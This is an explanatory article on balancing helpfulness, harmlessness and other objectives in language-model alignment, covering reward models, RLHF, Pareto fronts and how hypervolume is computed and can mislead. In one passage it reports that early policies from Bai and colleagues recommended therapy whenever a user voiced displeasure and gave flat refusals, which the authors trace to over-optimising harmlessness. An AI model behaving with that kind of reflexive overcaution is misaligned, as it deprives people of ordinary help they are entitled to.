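# Pareto fronts and hypervolume for balancing competing alignment objectives in language models

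## What does it mean for alignment objectives to compete, and what is a Pareto front?

Developers usually train a language model towards several objectives at once. The standard pair is helpfulness (giving people what they ask for) and harmlessness (doing no damage in the process), and some projects add humour, brevity or faithfulness to a source text. One answer can often serve all of these objectives, but past some point, improving on one means doing worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of achievable score combinations in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. Researchers use it to compare training methods and to build models whose balance between objectives a user can adjust. They most often use hypervolume to measure how well a method approximates the front.

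Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict on a single prompt. *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper on training with separate labels for safety, compares two responses to the question "How to become a serial killer". One refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers in full and is better structured. An annotator ranking for helpfulness should prefer the full answer, and one ranking for harmlessness should prefer the refusal. Both annotators are right, but a single ranking would have to discard one of their judgements. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, show the same conflict with a milder request, "Help me to lower my taxes". Tax evasion would be a helpful but illegal suggestion, while moving to a low-tax country would be a harmless one that is of no use to most people.

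### Learning a reward from comparisons

Training needs a number for each response, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. So developers collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them: a language model with an extra output layer that returns one score for a prompt and a response, and so stands in for human judgement. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the recipe to Christiano and colleagues (2017) and the statistics underneath it to Bradley and Terry (1952). The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

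P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

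The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The zero of a reward scale is therefore arbitrary. The fit also doesn't determine how many points of harmlessness are worth one point of helpfulness, since each reward model learns from its own comparisons.

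*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gave an early measurement of how far the two objectives diverge. The Anthropic researchers gathered two separate sets of comparisons. For one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the better response. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about the other quality would score around 50%, so these models tended to prefer the responses that were worse on it.

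Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the exercise with 54 small reward models trained on the same data. On an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, models trained only on harmlessness data chose correctly 18% of the time, models trained only on helpfulness data 87%, and models trained on both 88%, so mixing the data did not hurt performance on this test. On an adversarial test whose wrong answers look helpful but miss the instruction, the harmlessness-only models scored 74%, the helpfulness-only models 23%, and the mixed models 21%, so joint training lost the benefit of harmlessness training.

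On average, the mixed models got right only 57% of the cases that at least one specialist got right on helpfulness tasks, and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These averages probably overstate the interference. When the specialists disagree on a two-way choice, one of them has to be right, so the comparison includes lucky guesses that no single model could be expected to match. Bai and colleagues also found that larger reward models do better on both kinds of data and depend less on the proportions of the mix. Some of the tension between objectives comes from the requests themselves, but some arises because models are too small to tell the cases apart.

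### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. It helps to think of the language model as a policy, a rule π that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training starts from a base policy π₀, typically a model already fine-tuned on good examples, and looks for the policy that maximises

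average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes the new policy π for differing from π₀. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from π₀ can get high scores for poor answers. Without the penalty, the policy also tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. Practice varies a good deal, and Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

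The problem has an exact solution:

π★(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

To get the best policy, π★, we multiply the base policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the key step of the proof, which is to rewrite the objective for each prompt in terms of π★ as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π★). The first term does not depend on π. The second term is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π★, so π★ is the only best policy.

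To see the effect of β, suppose a prompt allows only two responses, a full answer with probability 0.8 under the base policy and a refusal with probability 0.2. The harmlessness reward model scores the refusal two points higher. With β = 1, the odds of a refusal are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.65. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.93, and with β = 10 only to 0.23. A response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

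The formula gives the best policy among all possible probability distributions for a given reward and β above zero. Training a real network may not reach that policy. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and takes a lot of computation even to estimate, so developers approach the optimum by trial and adjustment. The proof also treats the reward as fixed, and that reward may not match what people want.

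### Several rewards at once

With several objectives there is one reward model for each. Averaging each one's scores over prompts and over a policy's responses gives the policy's reward vector, one number per objective. To say which balance they want, developers or users supply a preference vector w: non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to one. The simplest way to use it is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization, which multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results:

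r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

Mukherjee and colleagues show that the weighted RLHF objective differs from the ordinary one only in its reward term. The exact solution also carries over. For many objectives, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives it as the base policy's probabilities multiplied by exp(r_w/β) and renormalised.

If a helpfulness reward model scores the full answer three points above the refusal in the two-response example, still with β = 1, putting all the weight on helpfulness gives the full answer a probability of 0.99. Equal weights give 0.87, and putting all the weight on harmlessness gives 0.35. At a helpfulness weight of 0.4, the weighted rewards cancel and the probability stays at its initial value of 0.8. This balance point depends on the reward scales, and doubling every harmlessness score would move it to about 0.57. A preference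 vector therefore has a definite meaning only once the reward scales are fixed. Lee and colleagues encounter this problem in a training method that labels the response with the higher weighted sum in each pair as better. Unless the rewards share a scale, the one that varies most decides the label.

Lee and colleagues trained a preference-conditioned model, a single model that takes the preference vector as part of its input, and asked it "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" under three different weightings. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others and recommended the sport. With equal weights, it gave much the same list but added a reminder to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and gave no answer.

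### Dominance and the front

Some comparisons between policies need no weights at all. One reward vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Here are five invented policies, each with its average score on two objectives:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 8 |

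B dominates D because it scores higher on both objectives. C dominates E because they tie on harmlessness and C is more helpful. Nothing in the table dominates A, B or C, so these three are Pareto-optimal, and their reward vectors, (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8), make up the Pareto front. Moving from A to B gains three points of harmlessness and loses four of helpfulness, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on a person's priorities. We can reject D without weighing the two objectives against each other, and B would still dominate it if we changed the units of either score.

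E is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available policy is strictly higher on every objective at once. To beat E on both objectives, a policy would need to score more than 8 on harmlessness, and none does. The distinction matters when a weight is zero. If all the weight is on harmlessness, C and E have the same weighted sum, so an optimiser may return E even though C is one point more helpful. This cannot happen when every weight is above zero because, as Lee and colleagues note, any policy that maximises the sum is then Pareto-optimal. Whether every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the sum for some choice of weights is a separate question.

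Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which policies it is compared with. A sixth policy at (6, 6), for example, would dominate B and remove it from the front. Nobody can list every possible policy for a language model, so experiments plot approximate fronts, made of the undominated points among the policies that were trained and scored. The scores are also averages, so B can dominate D and still give worse answers to particular prompts.

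Economists have long called an allocation of goods Pareto-efficient when no reallocation makes one person better off without making another worse off. Engineers applied the idea to design through multi-objective optimisation. From the 1980s on, researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning extended it to sequences of decisions, and language model researchers adopted it from that field.

Some pairs of objectives conflict more than others. Lee and colleagues took responses from a model not yet trained on either objective and measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree half the time. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on about 26% of pairs on both dialogue datasets tested, while the humour and helpfulness models agreed on 36% and 38%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the models for quality and faithfulness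 to the post agreed on 44%, close to unrelated, and the front was short. When the researchers used a different summary-quality model, their method's front shrank to a single point, and even training a separate policy for every preference vector spread the results only slightly.

The front also depends on which responses a model has learned to give. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues had policies that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, a problem they traced to the data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response in each pair, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was enough for a high score. The researchers wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks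 the person out of it. In the two-response example, where a full answer scores (3, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness and a refusal scores (0, 2), every mixture of the two is Pareto-optimal, including the untrained base policy. If a third response that scores (2, 1.8) is added, most of those mixtures are dominated. A measured trade-off may therefore reflect the range of responses a model has learned as much as a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

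### Choosing before or after training

A developer who knows the desired balance can fix the preference vector and train one policy for it. Optimisation researchers call this the a priori approach. The a posteriori approach first produces a range of policies spread along the front, so that someone can choose after seeing what each one does. Mukherjee and colleagues favour the second approach, arguing that people often cannot state their weights and that non-linear rewards and policies make it hard to predict how weights will affect behaviour. The two-response example shows this difficulty on a small scale, since few people would guess that weights of 0.4 and 0.6 leave the base policy unchanged.

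However, they define a priori methods unusually broadly, counting any method that takes a preference vector, even one that receives the vector only when a user types a prompt. A user who tries several weightings on one finished model and keeps the answer they like is, in practice, choosing afterwards. The weighted sum fits either approach, since a developer can train for one preference vector or sweep through many. Sweeping takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues needed eleven training runs and about 102 hours on an A100 graphics processor to cover eleven preference vectors with a 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the research therefore looks for ways to get the same spread of trade-offs with less computation.

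Choosing afterwards also means comparing sets of policies, one from each method, and dominance often cannot rank them. If one method yields A and C from the table and another yields only B, no policy in either set dominates any in the other. Hypervolume gives each set a single score, so the sets can still be compared.

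## What does hypervolume measure, and how is it computed?

Hypervolume is the size of the region of objective space that a set of reward vectors dominates. It is an area with two objectives, a volume with three, and extends to any number of objectives. The region needs a lower boundary, so researchers fix a reference point that is worse than every point in the set.

Suppose a method has produced three policies, with average helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 1: P at (0.9, 0.3), Q at (0.6, 0.6) and R at (0.2, 0.9). None of them dominates another. With the reference point at (0, 0), P dominates every combination with helpfulness below 0.9 and harmlessness below 0.3, which is a rectangle of area 0.27. Q's rectangle has area 0.36 and R's has 0.18. The rectangles overlap, and hypervolume counts each part of the covered region only once. For a set of reward vectors Y and a reference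 point z, the definition is

HV(Y) = vol{ x : x ≥ z, and x ≤ y for some y in Y }

Here vol is ordinary area or volume, and the inequalities must hold on every objective.

To find the area in the example, we can cut the region into horizontal strips at the three harmlessness scores. Each strip extends to the helpfulness score of the most helpful policy that reaches that height.

| Harmlessness | Policy that sets the width | Width × height | Area |
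|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | P | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Q | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | R | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |

The total is 0.51. Since both scores run from 0 to 1, the three policies together dominate 51% of all conceivable score combinations.

Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced the measure in the late 1990s to compare evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions and so return a set instead of a single answer. It was first called the "size of the space covered", according to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020), a survey of the algorithms for computing it. Much of that literature minimises costs, so its reference point sits above the points instead of below them. Language model researchers adopted the measure but use rewards instead of costs. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports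 it for alignment problems with up to ten objectives.

### The contribution of one policy

The hypervolume contribution of a point is the hypervolume the set would lose without it, or gain by adding it. Without P, the other two policies cover 0.42, so P contributes 0.09. Q contributes 0.12 and R contributes 0.06. These contributions add up to 0.27. The remaining 0.24 is covered by two or more rectangles, so it would stay covered if any one policy were removed.

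A point's contribution depends on the other points in the set as well as its own scores. Q contributes most here, although it has the top score on neither objective, because P and R leave a wide gap between them. If we add a policy at (0.5, 0.5), which only Q dominates, the total stays at 0.51, but Q's contribution falls to 0.06 because the new policy covers half of the area that only Q covered before. Two identical policies both contribute nothing. Duplicates and dominated points should therefore be removed before ranking policies by contribution.

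### Why researchers adopted it

The main attraction of hypervolume is that it agrees with dominance, a property known as Pareto compliance. One set dominates another if, for every point in the second set, the first has a point at least as good on every objective, and the reverse does not hold. The dominating set then has the larger hypervolume, because its rectangles cover everything the other set's rectangles cover, plus some extra area. This extra area lies just below a point in the dominating set for which the other set has no point at least as good on every objective. That point must lie strictly above the reference point on every objective, or its rectangle has no area. In the example, a policy at (1, 0) would be the most helpful of all, but its rectangle would have no height, so it would add nothing to the hypervolume.

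Guerreiro and colleagues write that only hypervolume and indicators based on it are strictly consistent with dominance between sets. Because hypervolume has this property, no set of available policies has a larger hypervolume than the full Pareto front.

A set with a higher hypervolume does not necessarily dominate the other. A single policy at (0.8, 0.7) has a hypervolume of 0.56, more than the 0.51 of P, Q and R together. It dominates Q, but P is still more helpful and R is still more harmless, so a user who cares mostly about one objective would be worse off with the single policy. From its higher score we can conclude only that the three policies do not dominate it. Similarly, in the example at the end of the previous section, policies A and C together score 30 measured from (0, 0) and B scores 25, though neither set dominates the other. A different reference point can reverse such a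 ranking.

Hypervolume is also monotone, meaning that adding a point never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that a given point adds less as the set grows. Q adds 0.36 to an empty set, 0.18 to a set that contains only P, and 0.12 to a set that contains P and R. In general, if A is a subset of B, then for any new point y

HV(A ∪ {y}) − HV(A) ≥ HV(B ∪ {y}) − HV(B)

because the larger set already covers at least as much of y's rectangle.

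Submodularity helps when a developer has trained many policies and wants to keep only a few. Finding the subset of a given size with the largest hypervolume is NP-hard for three or more objectives, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. A greedy method starts with the best single policy and repeatedly adds the one that increases hypervolume most. Because hypervolume is monotone and submodular, the result is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. When keeping two of the three example policies, this method picks Q and then P, which is the best pair, with a hypervolume of 0.45. The reverse method repeatedly discards the policy with the smallest contribution, and guarantees at least k/n of the best possible hypervolume when it keeps k of n policies. Both guarantees apply to choosing from a fixed list of finished policies, but not to adjusting a network's parameters by gradient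 steps, which may reach only a local optimum.

Hypervolume also avoids a problem that weighted sums have with the scale of the scores. Doubling every harmlessness score changes the trade-off that a given preference vector expresses. It also doubles the hypervolume of every set, provided the reference point's harmlessness value is doubled too, so the ranking of the sets stays the same.

### Exact computation

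Inclusion-exclusion is the most direct method. We add up the rectangles, subtract the overlap of each pair, add back the overlap of each triple, and so on with alternating signs. Every overlap is itself a rectangle that starts at the reference point, and its corner is the lowest score on each objective among the points involved. P and Q, for example, overlap up to (0.6, 0.3), an area of 0.18. The sum for the three policies is

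(0.27 + 0.36 + 0.18) − (0.18 + 0.06 + 0.12) + 0.06 = 0.51

The signs ensure that each location counts exactly once. A location inside all three rectangles is added three times, subtracted three times with the pairwise overlaps, and added back once with the triple overlap.

The method is easy to write down and works for any number of objectives, but it needs a term for every non-empty subset of the points, so each extra point roughly doubles the work. Three points require 7 terms, five require 31, and twenty require more than a million. Mukherjee and colleagues could use the formula directly because they trained only five policies by default.

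Dimension-sweep algorithms extend the strip method to more objectives. Suppose P, Q and R also have humour scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. We cut the volume into slabs at those levels. Between 0.6 and 0.8, only Q is present, and multiplying its area of 0.36 by the slab's height of 0.2 gives 0.072. Between 0.4 and 0.6, Q and R together cover 0.42, which gives 0.084. Below 0.4, all three together cover 0.51, which gives 0.204. The total volume is 0.36. The same method reduces a problem with k objectives to a series of problems with k − 1 objectives, and repeats until only areas remain.

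*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) credits this slicing algorithm to Zitzler and Knowles, who proposed it independently. Its basic form takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ steps for n points and k objectives. For 100 points and three objectives, that is about ten thousand steps, while inclusion-exclusion would need about 10³⁰ terms. For ten objectives, slicing would take about 10¹⁸ steps.

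Later algorithms reduce computation by storing partial results. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend one for three objectives that takes on the order of n log n steps, which is provably the best possible, and one for four objectives that takes on the order of n² steps. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes the hypervolume contribution of each new checkpoint during training, using a sweep that takes on the order of nᵏ⁻² log n steps. It tracks three objectives, so the sweep takes little computation compared with training the model.

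For four or more objectives, Chan's algorithm has the best known worst-case bound, roughly n^(k/3), but the survey found no available implementation. For seven or more objectives, the survey recommends methods that run quickly on many data sets but have worse guarantees. One of these, WFG, needs at least n^(k/2) log n steps in the worst case.

Bringmann and Friedrich proved that the running time of any exact method for computing hypervolume must grow faster than every polynomial in the number of objectives, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A single point's contribution to the hypervolume is harder still to compute, since even approximating it crudely is NP-hard. Computing a small contribution as the difference between two large hypervolumes can also lose most of its accuracy to rounding, so specialised algorithms directly measure the region that only that point dominates.

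### Estimating hypervolume from random directions

The simplest way to estimate hypervolume is to pick random points across the whole range of possible scores and count how many the set dominates. With 1,000 points in the example, the estimate typically differs from 0.51 by about 0.016.

Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, found a different route that splits hypervolume into many single-objective problems. Imagine a ray that leaves the reference point in a random direction λ, where λ has length one and no negative entries. The ray leaves the rectangle of a point y as soon as it reaches y's score on any one objective, at distance min(yᵢ/λᵢ). The farthest exit over all the points in the set marks the edge of the dominated region. Averaging over directions, with each distance raised to the power k, gives the hypervolume:

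HV(Y) = cₖ × average over λ of [ max over y in Y of s_λ(y − z) ]

s_λ(y) = [ min over i of max(0, yᵢ/λᵢ) ]ᵏ

The constant cₖ = π^(k/2) / (2ᵏ Γ(k/2 + 1)) depends only on the number of objectives, k. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For two objectives, the constant is π/4 and the formula is the standard one for area in polar coordinates. The hypervolume scalarization, s_λ, turns several rewards into one number, as a weighted sum does, but it uses only the reward that is lowest relative to the chosen direction and ignores any surplus in the others.

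For three directions, measured as angles from the helpfulness axis, the example policies score as follows:

| Direction | P | Q | R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 75° | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The average of the best scores is 0.73, and multiplying by π/4 gives an estimate of 0.57. The true hypervolume is 0.51, and using more directions brings the estimate closer to it. We pick the best policy for each direction before averaging because averaging each policy's scores first would only give the areas of the separate rectangles, and Q alone would score highest.

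The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of directions, so halving the error takes four times as many directions. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the number of objectives, k. Mukherjee and colleagues give the error as √(2ᵏ/N). This is close to what Zhang and Golovin's lemma implies for two or three objectives, but about eight times too small for ten.

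With scores between 0 and 1, the inequality behind the lemma requires about 46,000 directions to guarantee an error below 0.01 with 95% probability on two objectives, and about 1.1 billion on ten. These are worst-case figures, and typical errors are smaller. Scattering random points has a better worst-case guarantee, since about 18,000 points are enough for any number of objectives. But keeping the error below 0.01 means little in ten dimensions, where a policy that scores 0.5 on every objective dominates only about 0.001 of the space.

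### From measuring a front to finding one

Random directions are useful because they can guide a search. Each direction defines a single-objective problem, and every Pareto-optimal point above the reference point is the best solution for the direction from the reference point to it. An algorithm can draw directions at random, find a good point for each, and collect the results. Hypervolume regret, the usual measure of progress, is the hypervolume of the true front minus that of the points found so far.

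Zhang and Golovin study this in Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where each evaluation is expensive. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the most promising input for the current direction, evaluates that input and updates the model. Their theorem states that regret after T evaluations is at most of order

k² √(d γ_T ln T / T)

where d is the number of input variables and γ_T measures how much T observations can reveal about the objectives. The theorem assumes that each objective is a random draw from a known family of functions, a Gaussian process. For a common smooth family γ_T grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1), so with d fixed, regret would fall at nearly 1/√T. With the billions of parameters in a language model as inputs, the bound would be far too large to be of any use.

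The proof also appears to have a gap, because it bounds the average shortfall over all directions by the shortfall in the one direction used to choose the latest point. If the objectives were known exactly, that shortfall would be zero after the first step, and the argument would imply that one point covers the whole front.

A later paper, *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret* (Zhang, 2024), deals with coverage separately. It assumes that an optimiser finds the exact best point for each of T random directions, and bounds how quickly these points fill the region under the front. For k objectives, the regret is with high probability at most of order T^(−1/(k+1)), whatever the shape of the front, as long as the chosen points stay within fixed limits above the reference point. The paper also constructs a case in which no algorithm can choose T points with regret below order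 T^(−1/(k−1)). The front is usually a surface with k − 1 dimensions, and T points spread over it leave gaps of about that width.

The paper's abstract gives the rate as T^(−1/k) and calls it optimal with matching lower bounds, but the exponents of the upper and lower bounds in the formal theorems do not quite match. For two objectives, halving the regret takes eight times as many points at the guaranteed rate and twice as many at the lower bound's rate. For ten objectives, the factors are 2,048 and 512. The constructed case also casts doubt on the 2020 theorem, because with five objectives, regret in that case cannot fall faster than T^(−1/4), which is much slower than 1/√T. When the objectives are unknown linear functions, Zhang's bound has one term for learning them, which falls at nearly 1/√T, and another for covering the front, which falls at T^(−1/(k+1)).

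For language models, T would be the number of trained policies. When T is as small as the eleven in Lee and colleagues' work, the hidden constants matter more than the exponents.

In 2020, hypervolume scalarization did slightly better than weighted sums on pairs of standard test functions, though the difference was hard to see when the front was nearly convex. In 2024, Zhang found a clearer advantage on simulated problems with ten objectives. He also compared hypervolume scalarization with a greedy method that always picks the point with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. The two were competitive overall, but the greedy method favoured the middle of the front, while scalarization with random directions reached further towards the ends.

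*Top-k Pareto Bandits* (2026) uses random directions as baselines for algorithms that must choose several options in each round. One baseline ranks all the options by a single random direction and takes the top few. Another draws a new direction for each option it selects, so the selected options can have different trade-offs.

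## When does a larger hypervolume fail to mean a better set of trade-offs?

If one front dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume, but one alignment method rarely dominates another. More often, one method does better in the middle of the front and another at the ends. Their hypervolume ranking then depends on where researchers put the reference point, how they scale the rewards, and how many policies and prompts they test. A model can also reach a high hypervolume while ignoring the trade-off a user asked for.

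### The choice of reference point

Let set X contain one balanced policy at (0.6, 0.6), and let set Y contain two specialists at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). Neither set dominates the other. With the reference point at (0, 0), Y has the larger hypervolume, 0.45 to 0.36. With the reference point at (0.3, 0.3), X has the larger hypervolume, 0.09 to 0, because each specialist only equals the reference point on one objective and so adds no area. As the reference point moves up the diagonal, X overtakes Y at (0.15, 0.15), where both hypervolumes are 0.2025.

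A distant reference point favours specialists. Moving it from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) adds strips along the bottom and left of the covered region, and the size of those strips depends only on the best score the set reaches on each objective. Y now has the larger hypervolume, 3.25 to 2.56. If the reference point is far enough away, the strips make up most of the hypervolume and the policies in between hardly affect it.

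Alignment papers choose the reference point in several ways. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score on each objective over all the methods and preference vectors they compare, then subtract a tenth of the range. This gives every tested policy a rectangle with some area, but it makes each method's hypervolume depend on which other methods are compared. With only X and Y, the scores on each objective run from 0.3 to 0.9, so the reference point is (0.24, 0.24) and X wins by 0.130 to 0.076. Adding a third method whose only policy scores (0, 0), worse than every other policy on both objectives, lowers the reference point to (−0.09, −0.09) and reverses the ranking, so that Y wins by 0.620 to 0.476.

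Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 and measure hypervolume from the origin. This makes the reference point easy to state and caps hypervolume at 1. But the rescaling needs a minimum and a maximum for each objective. If these come from the compared methods' own scores, adding the weak competitor again reverses the ranking. X wins by 0.25 to 0 without it, but Y wins by 0.56 to 0.44 once it is included.

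*APEX* (2026), a paper on training an image generator for four objectives, uses the base model's scores as the reference point. Hypervolume then counts only improvements over the starting point, which is often what a developer wants to know. But a policy that scores below the base model on any objective has a hypervolume of zero. One specialist, trained only to render legible text, raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and also scored higher on a model of human preferences. Its hypervolume was still 0.00, because its image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.06 on a five-point scale and its aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.32 out of ten.

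Hypervolume can also mislead when a model scores only slightly above the base model on one objective. For a single model, hypervolume is the product of the gains on all objectives, so one tiny gain makes the whole product tiny. The paper's own method scored 4.49, about eleven times the 0.41 of a baseline with fixed weights, although the baseline rendered text more accurately. Much of that ratio comes from the aesthetic score, where the baseline gained 0.12 points and the new method 0.53. If the base model had scored just 0.1 points lower on aesthetics, the ratio would have been about seven. The results come from single training runs, so a 0.1-point shift could be chance.

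*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests reinforcement learning on simulated resource allocation for a city. For problems with few enough outcomes to list, it divides a method's hypervolume by that of the true front. A ratio of 1 means a perfect front, and readers can compare ratios across problems with different numbers of objectives. They can't compare raw hypervolumes this way. If every score lies 10% further above the reference point, hypervolume rises by 21% with two objectives and by 159% with ten. Language model researchers cannot use the ratio, since nobody knows the true front.

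### Rewards without natural units

Linear rescaling preserves the ranking of sets by hypervolume if the reference point is rescaled too, but nonlinear rescaling may change it. In the example, Y has the larger hypervolume, 0.45 to X's 0.36. Cubing every score reverses that ranking, even though each objective still orders the policies as before and no dominance relation changes. With the reference point at (0, 0), X's policy moves to (0.216, 0.216) and has a hypervolume of 0.047, while Y's specialists move to (0.729, 0.027) and (0.027, 0.729) and together cover 0.039.

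How much this matters depends on whether the original units mean anything. Reward model units partly do, because under the Bradley-Terry model each extra point of lead over another response multiplies the odds of being preferred by the same factor. But a researcher could just as reasonably report the percentage of people who prefer a response, and converting points to percentages is a nonlinear rescaling. Lee and colleagues score humour and faithfulness with classifiers and use the logit, the logarithm of the odds that a response is humorous or faithful, but the probability would have been an equally natural choice.

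Converting each response's score to a preference probability before averaging can even change which policy is better on a single objective. Suppose one policy always scores one point above a fixed rival answer, while a second ties with the rival half the time and beats it by 2.1 points the other half. The second policy has the higher average lead, 1.05 points, but people would prefer its answers to the rival only 70% of the time, compared with 73% for the first. Dominance therefore depends on the units of the individual rewards, and a result that holds in both points and percentages deserves more trust than one that holds in only one of them.

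### Noise and the number of points

Each average reward has some error because it comes from a limited number of prompts. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how much reward scores vary between test answers. For the helpfulness of the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation is 1.9 points. An average of such scores would typically be off by about 0.19 points with 100 prompts and 0.06 points with 1,000. The two most helpful models in that comparison differ by 0.02 points, which is less than either error.

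These errors inflate the hypervolume of a set of models on average. Suppose two copies of one model each have true scores of (0.6, 0.6), and each measured score is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal chance. One copy alone has an average hypervolume of 0.36, which matches its true value. The two copies together should also cover 0.36, but they average 0.4175, because scores measured too high extend the covered region, while the other copy's rectangle can cover area lost to scores measured too low. The two rectangles overlap only up to the lower measured score on each objective, which averages 0.55. The overlap therefore averages 0.55² = 0.3025, and the combined area averages 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.3025 = 0.4175.

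| Copies of the same model | Average measured hypervolume |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.418 |
| 5 | 0.474 |
| 11 | 0.488 |

Lee and colleagues use eleven preference vectors in their two-objective tests. With eleven copies of one model, measurement errors make the hypervolume in this example 36% too high, although a user gains nothing from having identical models. The measured hypervolume can never pass 0.49 here, but with normally distributed errors it would keep rising slowly as the number of copies grew. A method that has collapsed to a single behaviour can therefore appear to have found a range of trade-offs. The same thing happens when researchers test many checkpoints from a training run and keep the undominated ones, which is one reason to ask how Mukherjee and colleagues picked the points they plotted.

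Even without noise, extra points also raise hypervolume by filling gaps along the front. If the true front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), five evenly spaced policies between the ends cover 0.417 and eleven cover 0.458, out of a possible 0.5. Researchers can test a single preference-conditioned model at as many preference vectors as they like, while a method that trains one policy per vector needs a new training run for each. Fifty points from the conditioned model would have a higher hypervolume than five separately trained policies, even if both methods reached the same front. Testing every method at the same preference vectors, as Lee and colleagues do, avoids this advantage.

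Lee and colleagues also repeat their experiments with five random seeds. On BeaverTails, a set of questions that often invite harmful answers, their preference-conditioned model MAESTRO scored 10.59 ± 0.22 for harmlessness and helpfulness. The best competitor scored 9.48 ± 0.11, so the lead is well outside the spread. On summaries of Reddit posts, MAESTRO scored 1.478 ± 0.111 and the best competitor 1.470 ± 0.026, which is effectively a tie. Repeated runs show how much results vary, but averaging them doesn't remove the upward bias, because every run has it. Using more prompts reduces the bias. Researchers could also estimate it by measuring one policy eleven times on separate batches of prompts and comparing the joint hypervolume of all eleven results with the average hypervolume of a single batch.

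### Whether users get the trade-off they ask for

Hypervolume depends on the reward vectors a model produces, but not on which request produced which vector. We can imagine three preference-conditioned models based on the policies P at (0.9, 0.3), Q at (0.6, 0.6) and R at (0.2, 0.9) from the previous section. The matched model behaves like P when a user puts all the weight on helpfulness, like Q when the weights are equal, and like R when all the weight is on harmlessness. The reversed model swaps P and R. The fixed model behaves like Q for every request.

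| Measure | Matched | Reversed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Mean inner product | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Worst-preference score | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
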